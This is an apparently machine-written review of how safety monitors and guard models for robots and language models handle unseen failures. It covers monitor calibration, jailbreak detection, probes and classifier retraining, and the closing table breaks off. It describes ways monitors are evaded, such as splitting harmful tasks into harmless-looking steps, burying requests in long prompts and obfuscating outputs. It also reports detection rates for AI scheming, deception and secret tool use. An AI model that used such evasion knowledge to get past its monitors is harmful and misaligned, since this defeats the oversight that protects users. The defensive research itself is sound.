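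Podolinsky and colleagues tested this in 14 simulated experiments with lenient false alarm targets of 10% to 50%. On familiar tasks, both targets held whenever the method produced a threshold, but for most targets the method produced no threshold in four to seven of the 14 experiments. A standard constant threshold calibrated on successes always exists, but it met its false alarm target in only 57% to 71% of experiments. They think such a threshold gives a false sense of safety. Its success rate is roughly what one should expect from a guarantee that holds only on average, given the 44% chance calculated above.

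### How the assumption fails

All these bounds assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-back cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but real violations often don't.

**Filtered logs.** In the earlier example, the company recorded 90% of falls but only 5% of scrapes, so the log contained nine falls for every scrape, although scrapes were twice as common. Suppose a threshold misses 2% of falls and 32% of scrapes. Its miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5% on the log but 22% on the street. Holding back more violations from the same log would not reveal the difference.

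Changing the equipment, software or tasks can shift the scores of both safe and unsafe trips. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that researchers usually calibrate on familiar tasks because they have no runs of the new ones, and reports that the scores of successful runs stayed similar on new tasks. But when Podolinsky and colleagues tested new tasks, the standard thresholds met their false alarm target in at most 21% of experiments. Their own method met its false alarm target in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it produced a threshold, and its early detection target in 57% to 90%. Excluding the experiments where it produced no threshold probably favours their method, and only seven to ten experiments remained for most targets.

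Someone attacking a language model will look for requests that score low. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) calibrate on malicious conversations to stop a chatbot before it shows a harmful answer. They point out that their guarantee allows attackers to change tactics during a conversation, because only whole conversations have to be exchangeable. Exchangeability holds if each conversation comes from an attacker picked at random from the same pool, but it fails if attackers learn which tactics work and share them, since an attack that made up 1% of the calibration set can then become most of the traffic.

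Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others. The bound held in most but not all cases. This is encouraging for new attacks that resemble old ones, but nobody had designed the three test strategies to evade this monitor.

### Correcting for a known shift

If engineers know how the mix of violations will change, they can weight the held-back violations to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the standard approach, which weights each case by how common such cases will be divided by how common they were in the calibration data. Engineers then set the threshold using the share of the total weight that falls below it, instead of the number of violations.

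For falls and scrapes, the ratio is proportional to 1/r, where r is the recording probability, so each scrape counts as much as 18 falls. This restores the 5% bound if r is correct, but it reduces the effective sample size. By a standard formula, 90 falls and 10 scrapes with these weights carry about as much information as 22 equally weighted violations. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that results can vary widely when the effective sample size is small. If the log contains no scrapes, weighting can't correct for their absence.

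Engineers who don't know the ratios can try to estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with four safety classifiers that flag harmful text. For three of them, the old and new inputs were perfectly separable in the safety classifier's many internal features. Every weight fell to the minimum allowed, so the correction disappeared without warning. Compressing the features to 32 numbers raised coverage (the share of inputs whose true label was among those the method allowed) by 33 percentage points for one safety classifier and 20.5 for another, on the one type of shift where Leong measured the effect.

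*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach and calculates how much of the guarantee remains when the assumption fails. With fixed weights w_i for the held-back violations, the bound becomes

P(miss) ≤ α + Σ w̃_i d_i,

where α is the target and w̃_i is w_i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance d_i runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the probabilities would change if violation i and the new one swapped places. If all 99 violations had equal weights and a distance of 0.1, a 5% bound would rise to almost 15%.

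For gradual change, such as wear on the robots' wheels, engineers can give recent violations more weight because their distances are probably smaller. But if each violation counts 5% less than the next newer one, the 99 violations have a total weight of only about 19, roughly the minimum for a 5% target. Engineers can't calculate the distances from the log because the distances depend on future violations, so the formula shows how quickly the guarantee weakens but not whether a particular monitor still has one.

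### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Engineers can also calibrate each group of cases separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues suggest that drivers would want the same miss rate whether or not it is raining. The monitor can check for rain before it chooses a threshold, so engineers need only enough held-back violations from each kind of weather.

Guaranteeing a bound for each kind of violation is harder, because the monitor can't know whether a robot is about to fall from a kerb or hit a glass door. Engineers can calculate a threshold for each kind and use the lowest. Each bound then holds, but the kind that the monitor recognises worst determines the false alarm rate for all trips.

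The fleet has too few violations to do this well. It could hold back 19 of its 45 kerb falls and guarantee a bound of 5% for falls. The other 29 kinds that appear more than once average about four violations each. Holding back all four would lower the bound only to 1/5, or 20%, and leave none of that kind for training. For a kind with no recorded violations, n is zero, and a monitor has a guarantee only if it flags at least some trips regardless of their score.

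## Misuse classifiers for language models

Unlike the robot fleet's engineers, a company that runs a chatbot can easily create examples of violations that have never happened. It can have a language model write thousands of harmful requests of a kind no user has sent yet, without hurting anyone. Researchers can therefore test guard models on new kinds of failure more directly than they can test robot monitors.

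### Where the training examples come from

The closest equivalent of the robots' log is flagged traffic. A company runs a classifier on its users' conversations, staff review the ones it flags, and the confirmed violations become training examples. Harmful conversations that the classifier misses stay in the log as ordinary traffic, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that the classifier alone recovers none of them. If the company retrains only on flagged conversations, a kind of misuse that the classifier always misses never becomes a training example, like the quiet scrapes in the fleet's log. Staff could look for such misuse with a random audit like the one suggested for the fleet.

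Companies also collect attacks from red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Red-teamers can find kinds of misuse that no ordinary user has tried. But their attempts poorly predict how common each kind will be, because what red-teamers try depends on their task and the payment offered.

Many researchers rely on public datasets, which define harm in different ways. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine of these datasets and used AI models from three companies to relabel all 32,460 conversations with one list of 15 unsafe categories. A label was accepted only if all three models gave the same safe-or-unsafe judgment and the same categories. The models' labels differed on 12,327 conversations (38%), which human annotators then settled.

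The remaining source is text that a language model generates from written rules. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that asking a model for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects the model's own alignment, not the policy the builder wants to enforce. Many of the examples are harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to refuse too much. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), generated prompts also tend to look too clean, so a classifier may learn to recognise generated text instead of harmful text. HaloGuard's generator therefore imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts in both harmful and harmless examples, so that style doesn't reveal the label.

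### Differences from physical systems

Whether a chatbot's answer is a violation usually depends on someone's policy, unlike whether a robot has hit a wall. A question about lethal doses might be acceptable in a hospital's system and unacceptable in a homework app for children. Mo and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks rules about agents but may not fit any category in a policy about harmful content. When a company rewrites its policy, the correct label for an old record can change.

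There is also no known equation that extends the boundary between safe and harmful requests beyond the recorded examples, whereas the braking formula v²/2a gave the robots' correct stopping distance at a speed that was not in their log.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove guarantees for guard models anyway. They note that harmful behaviour has no natural formal specification in text, and that researchers have no workable way to define a small neighbourhood around a sentence as they can around a robot's position. They worked instead with the list of numbers that a classifier computes from a text just before its final score. They drew a box around these numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and found the lowest score anywhere in the box:

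z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b,

where w_i are the classifier's weights, l_i and u_i are the edges of the box, and b is a constant. In all three classifiers they trained, this score was below the alarm threshold, so part of the "harmful" box counted as harmless. They got the same result with several smaller boxes. This is weaker evidence of a real gap than it may sound. A box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions is mostly empty, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn its worst corner back into text, so perhaps no text would ever land there.

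Users can adapt to the monitor, which is probably the most important difference from physical hazards such as kerbs. Someone whose request is blocked can rephrase it. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on harmful tasks for AI agents that operate computers, with each task split into steps that look harmless separately. No model flagged more than 5% of tasks from the first step alone, and the best model flagged 27% when given all the steps. Three versions of another guard model, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17%, which suggests that their training data limited them more than their size did.

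Text has a clear advantage over physical simulation because a harmful request written by a language model is already a harmful request, whereas a simulated fall can differ from a real one if the simulator gets the friction wrong. A guard model is also usually built from a language model trained on text that covers most forms of harm, so in principle it contains some knowledge of dangers missing from its safety training.

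### Withholding seven kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues tested the limits of that knowledge with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), published in May 2026. They couldn't use existing guard models, because companies train those on huge safety datasets that may contain any known kind of failure. So they trained their own from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on 85,164 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure. The prompts came from a public dataset. A language model wrote replies with various levels of harmful intent, and another model rated how harmful each reply was.

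They also trained two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measures perplexity, or how surprising each word is on average to a language model trained on the safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal activations in the guard model and those of the safe training conversations. They add either score, or an average of the two, to the guard model's score:

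S = S_guard + λ S_OOD.

They chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no example of a withheld kind influenced the choice. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall as a percentage.

| Kind of conversation | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
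| Withheld: jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Withheld: deceiving the user about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Withheld: using tools secretly against the user | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Withheld: writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Withheld: scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Withheld: extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
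| Withheld: manipulating the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report average recalls of 38.8% for the guard model, 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with both scores. Their numbers give these averages only if the familiar unsafe conversations are counted as an eighth kind. The averages over the seven withheld kinds alone are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. Using 31.3% instead of 38.8% lowers the earlier estimate of the fleet's overall recall from 83% to 82%.

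Results varied widely around the average. The guard model caught most attempts to manipulate the user but almost none of the failures that involved tools or code. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data always succeeded and belonged to conversations labelled safe, so the guard model learned to treat tool calls as safe. A log can therefore teach a monitor to treat the context in which a danger occurs as a sign of safety, which is worse than teaching it nothing about the danger.

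Recall on manipulation may be high partly because manipulation is close to the training data. To check that the withheld kinds were really absent, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the training conversations for each one. It flagged manipulation in 7.8% of the guard model's training data, more than any other withheld kind. They attribute most such matches to mistakes by the checking model.

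The detectors of unfamiliar conversations also missed some kinds of failure. Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many of the words are unusual, but poorly on a false report about a tool, where a few odd words barely change the average for a long and otherwise ordinary conversation. In a larger guard model, Feng and colleagues found that the activations of familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance helped most with kinds of failure far from that line, such as insecure code, but with the Gemma model it raised recall on insecure code only from zero to 1.8%.

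### The cost of flagging unfamiliar conversations

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the training data. Feng and colleagues also tested 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both scores raised it to 97.8%. A company that deployed the version with the highest recall would block nearly every conversation in Swahili.

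Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis score fixed most of this. The combined monitor then flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, and its reported average recall stayed at 44.8%. The repair needs few examples, but someone first has to notice that the monitor is blocking Swahili speakers, and the same thing could happen with the next unfamiliar language or file format. Harmful conversations in Swahili would presumably also look less unusual after the repair.

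Lowering the guard model's threshold is a simpler way to catch more failures. When Feng and colleagues let the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its reported average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, nearly as much as it did from adding both scores. Which option raises fewer false alarms depends on how many of a company's harmless conversations are unlike the training data.

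Larger guard models did somewhat better on withheld kinds, but increasing model size was an inefficient way to improve detection. With another family of language models, Qwen2.5, a guard model with 32 billion parameters caught an average of 28.5% across the seven withheld kinds. One with 1.5 billion parameters caught 29.9% when Feng and colleagues added both scores.

### Whether more varied examples help

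Real guard models train on many more kinds of failure than the one in this test, and a model that has learned enough kinds might recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the withheld kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

An improvement could come from the variety of the added kinds, or from one of them resembling the kind in the test, as the two kinds of deception about tools resemble each other. To separate these explanations, they compared two arrangements for each test kind. In the first, which they call the union, they trained six guard models, each with a different one of the other six kinds added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained a single model on all six kinds together. Both arrangements can benefit from a similar kind, but only the single model learns from all the kinds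 at once.

With Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 81.6% of scheming, compared with 58.4% for the union, and 40.7% of secret tool use, compared with 23.5%. On the other five kinds it did slightly better or slightly worse. It still caught only 1.9% of insecure code. The single model caught more scheming than the union with all six language models tested, but it did not always catch more secret tool use. With the largest Qwen model, it caught 0.5% of secret tool use, compared with 3.9% for the union.

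Feng and colleagues conclude that builders should not rely on varied data alone. That seems right, though the comparison is a little unfair to the single model, because the union has six chances to catch each conversation and its false positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The absolute figures are also fairly encouraging. Training on the other six kinds of misuse raised average recall on the withheld kind from 31.3% to 51.8%. Some of that gain came from kinds similar to the withheld one, but a company with a varied log will often have a similar kind on record too.

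### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's study of malicious prompts shows another way collected examples can mislead a monitor. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations instead of its text, on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Their AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits all the prompts at random, but 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test described earlier.

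Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 with all four language models whose activations Fomin used, and leaving datasets out lowered it by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results on individual datasets were erratic. On a set of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% with one language model and none with another. A builder who had only the cross-validation result could not have predicted either figure.

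A probe can do well by recognising a prompt's dataset if that dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless. The datasets are easy to recognise, since a classifier trained to name them was right 96.6% of the time. But this can't explain the whole gap between the two tests, which was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out dataset i, and took the worst case:

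r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature with r_j near 1 is useful whichever datasets are in the training data. Of the 50 most influential features in one model, 14 had r_j below 0.5, meaning that they lost over half their weight, or changed sign, when a single dataset was left out. Yet removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

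The problem is hard to fix because the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the examples, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

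Mo and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained well-known guard models on seven of their nine sources and tested them on the other two. The F1 score for detecting unsafe conversations fell from about 90 to 66 for one model and from 91 to 37 for another. Part of the drop may be because unsafe conversations were rarer in the two withheld sources, which lowers F1. Accuracy fell much less, from 88% to 85% and from 89% to 81%.

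*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports what looks like a much better result for a classifier that never trained on certain risk topics. On three of the four topics tested, it did about as well as a version trained on all of them. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy dropped noticeably, to 62.2%. Its developers conclude that it learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. But the withheld prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so both would share any quirks of that dataset. The task was also easier than Feng and colleagues' test, because requests for help with fraud and with violence may share a lot of wording, whereas insecure code has very little in common with either.

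### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Sometimes builders know how real use will differ from their training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs almost no extra computation, because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, but users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), and training on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much.

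To test the probes on long prompts, researchers surrounded short requests with huge amounts of code. The table shows the percentage of attacks each classifier missed and the percentage of long harmless prompts it flagged.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
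| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Selected new probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above an alarm threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1. An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but the combined weight of hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still exceed theirs.

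The selected probe calculates a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. In the invented example, the result is 5 regardless of the prompt's length. However, a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly by accident. One design that used only the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 sets of weights caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

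Of the methods in these studies, the probe built by Kramár and colleagues is the closest to the braking formula, because its design uses a known fact about the structure of the new cases. A harmful request stays harmful wherever it appears in a long prompt. Building this fact into the probe let it handle inputs far longer than any in its training data, but does not help it detect requests that are harmful in a new way.

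They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. They use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and pass the rest to Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty is wide. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

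Google has since deployed probes of this sort in Gemini. But the selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several conversation turns, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had disguised. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

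### Training from written rules

Anthropic wrote down what its classifiers should block instead of waiting for it to appear in a log. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that names harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests that span these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Other programs then translate and paraphrase the text and apply known types of jailbreak to it. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

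They used this data to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's replies. The second updates its score after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

Anthropic tested a prototype publicly, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer most questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

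Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. The protected model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

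The 95% block rate is good evidence that a monitor can recognise a known harm in a new disguise. It doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a harm that the constitution leaves out, because every attempt concerned one of ten questions about chemical weapons. A constitution has an advantage over records of past violations because it can include dangers that no log contains, but, as with a simulator, somebody has to think of those dangers first. Blocking 95% of attempts also gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of getting through within 14 attempts.

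In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor. Further testing had found two classes of attack that they call reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks, both of which evaded the earlier system. They responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with the request that led to it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they added lighter first stages that pass on only suspicious conversations.

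In the final system, a probe checks every conversation and refers about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those, the system uses a weighted average of the two scores. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Training the probe raised the same labelling problem as the seconds before a robot's fall. Each conversation has one label, but the probe has to give a score after every token, and a conversation that turns harmful may begin exactly like a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the penalty at each position t by

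w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant. Positions with low scores get very little weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for passing the innocent opening of a harmful conversation. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty.

The table compares the four systems tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

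| System | Cost relative to earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier system's 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%, so the new design probably accounts for a small part of that improvement.

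There is less evidence on robustness. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in the same number of queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

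## Retraining a monitor after deployment

A monitor's training data go out of date for several reasons. The company updates its robots' software, and the new version makes different mistakes. Pedestrians learn that the robots always give way and start stepping in front of them. The monitor also changes the data whenever it stops a robot. Researchers often call all of these changes concept drift.

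### When the monitored system improves

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that making a neural network a safer driver can make a car with a safety monitor less safe. They saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in the driving simulator CARLA, on the same 2,400 trips in four levels of traffic. The monitor was a fixed, hand-written program that measured the distance and speed of objects ahead with a laser scanner and braked to avoid a crash. They ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash.

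With twice the default number of vehicles on the road and no monitor, the second version of the driver crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the fifth crashed 0.51 times, or 26% less often. But the monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes and only 60% of the fifth's, so with the monitor on, the fifth version crashed 18% more often than the second (0.204 times per kilometre against 0.173).

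The crash rate with a monitor is the rate without it multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent. Extra training between the second and fifth versions cut the crash rate without the monitor by 26%, but the share of crashes the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%. As a result, the crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%. It also rose in the other three levels of traffic, by 4% to 14%. Anyone who assumed that the monitor would work as well with the fifth version as with the second would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

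Terrosi and colleagues explain that training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent and left more of those it couldn't. They present the result as proof that this can happen, but don't claim that it is common. Even the best version crashed about every three kilometres without the monitor, and a mature car might behave differently.

A more recent experiment found the same decline in a monitor, but the system as a whole did not become less safe. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated a robot arm that had to put a cube in a tray, while a vision-language model judged from a camera image whether it had succeeded. In one kind of failure, a "hover", the arm still held the cube above the tray floor. Training the arm cut hovers from 15.9% of runs to 1.8%. The share of hovers that the judge mistook for successes rose from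 31.1% to 50.0%, but hovers were so much rarer that missed hovers fell from 5.0% of runs to 0.9%.

The trained arm's remaining hovers were more often below the rim of the tray, which hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge missed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. These were all new instances of a known kind of failure, so a monitor can get worse at detecting a kind well represented in its log. The size of the effect may depend on how Guan and colleagues updated the arm's controller. When they refitted it to all its runs, including the failures, the miss rate still rose to 41.4%. They recommend reporting both the number of misses per run and the share of failures missed, since either figure alone would be misleading here.

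### When attackers change their methods

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly new attacks make a chatbot's jailbreak detector obsolete. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where people voted for jailbreak templates. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates, favouring those with many votes or rapidly rising vote counts, and added a different harmful request to each.

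In one study, a detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. Retraining every week on correct labels for every prompt gave the same 0.3%.

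This result is striking, but the dataset favoured self-labelling. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average. A detector that recognised the first few uses of a template could learn from them and apply that to the many later uses. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

### Slow drift and sudden change

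An example shows why self-labelling can work. Suppose a robot's tilt sensor reads at least 8 degrees before a fall and at most 4 degrees in ordinary driving, and the alarm threshold is 6. As the sensor ages, its readings drop by 1.5 degrees a month. After one month, it reads at least 6.5 degrees before a fall and at most 2.5 in ordinary driving, so the old threshold still labels every reading correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the threshold to 4.5, the middle of the new gap. After another month, readings before a fall can be as low as 5 degrees. The new threshold catches all of them, while the original would miss any below 6.

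If the readings had dropped by 3 degrees all at once, the original threshold would have labelled some falls as ordinary driving. Retraining on those labels would have taught the monitor to ignore such falls.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this. Self-labelling keeps errors under control if each shift ρ is smaller than the margin γ, the distance that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples. Errors can still build up. At each step, the limit on the classifier's loss is multiplied by

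2/(1 − ρ/γ),

with some further terms for imperfect data. If each shift is half the margin, the factor is 4, and after four rounds of retraining the limit is 256 times as high. This is a worst case, but they also constructed examples in which the loss really does grow exponentially.

In practice, retraining in small steps can help a good deal. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell male from female pupils in school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the later portraits raised accuracy only to 77%, but retraining it step by step through the decades in between raised accuracy to 84%. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) warns that large shifts between steps make the classifier's labels worse, which harms the final classifier.

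Self-training requires the examples themselves to change gradually, and a gradual change in their proportions is not enough. It did not help when Kumar and colleagues slowly mixed images from the final period into the earlier ones. A new kind of violation might grow from nothing to a tenth of all violations over a year, but even its first example may look nothing like the violations in the log. The monitor would then label these new violations safe every week and train on those labels.

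Self-labelling also needs a good initial detector and frequent retraining. When Piet and colleagues trained the first detector on only a week of labelled data and retrained it weekly on its own labels, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when retrained on correct labels. When retrained every two months, it caught 95.5%, the same as with no retraining.

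*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, a detector of malicious Android apps that updated itself with its own labels. When other researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, it trained on its own wrong labels and its performance suddenly collapsed. Alam and colleagues found that malicious apps change more than harmless ones, so a detector becomes less confident about the apps it most needs to learn. Their method therefore uses separate confidence thresholds for malicious and harmless apps when it decides which of its own labels to keep.

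### Checking what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a second detector for jailbreaks that look unlike any in the training data. Instead of classifying a prompt's wording, it tests the prompt's effect:

1. A moderation program checks the chatbot's reply and passes on only prompts that produced a harmful one.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which might be a jailbreak.
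3. The detector combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the text counts as a jailbreak.

This detector needs no training on jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply, fewer than the self-labelling detector caught. But it did much better on two types of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% of the first type and 79% of the second, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector.

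The test works because a reusable jailbreak has the same effect whatever it looks like. The test can't detect a new type of harm that the moderation program doesn't recognise. It also confirms an attack only after the chatbot has written a harmful reply, so it is better suited to finding new training examples than to blocking the first attack. A contact sensor on a delivery robot has a similar role, because it registers a scrape whatever caused it.

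### Learning from one example

A language model can write many imitations of a newly discovered attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested whether these imitations could be used to retrain a guard model, starting from one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers retrained the guard model on them. The success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants of the strategies that were not in the training data, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

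After retraining without the imitations, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with the full number of imitations.

Most of the variants that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" were new instances of a known kind. For example, one strategy hides a request in a code. The training example used a letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. Another strategy fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers, and its variant just used more of them. The guard model always had an example of the underlying strategy, so the 15-fold reduction is little evidence of how it would handle a strategy that nobody has observed. Peng and colleagues also note that responding quickly may not be enough if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

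*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model in a working product, which the Chinese company Sangfor has retrained to handle new threats since April 2026. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless conversations. The system retrains the guard model mainly on those that the current version gets wrong or is unsure about, along with data kept from earlier rounds. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The six studied in detail each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The one failure was an attack in a language that the generating models handled badly.

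Their results also show how much training on one new threat helps with the next. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for five of the six threats, in the order the company added them. It omits the first, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese.

| New threat | Original model | After training on earlier threats only | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about national territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
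| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
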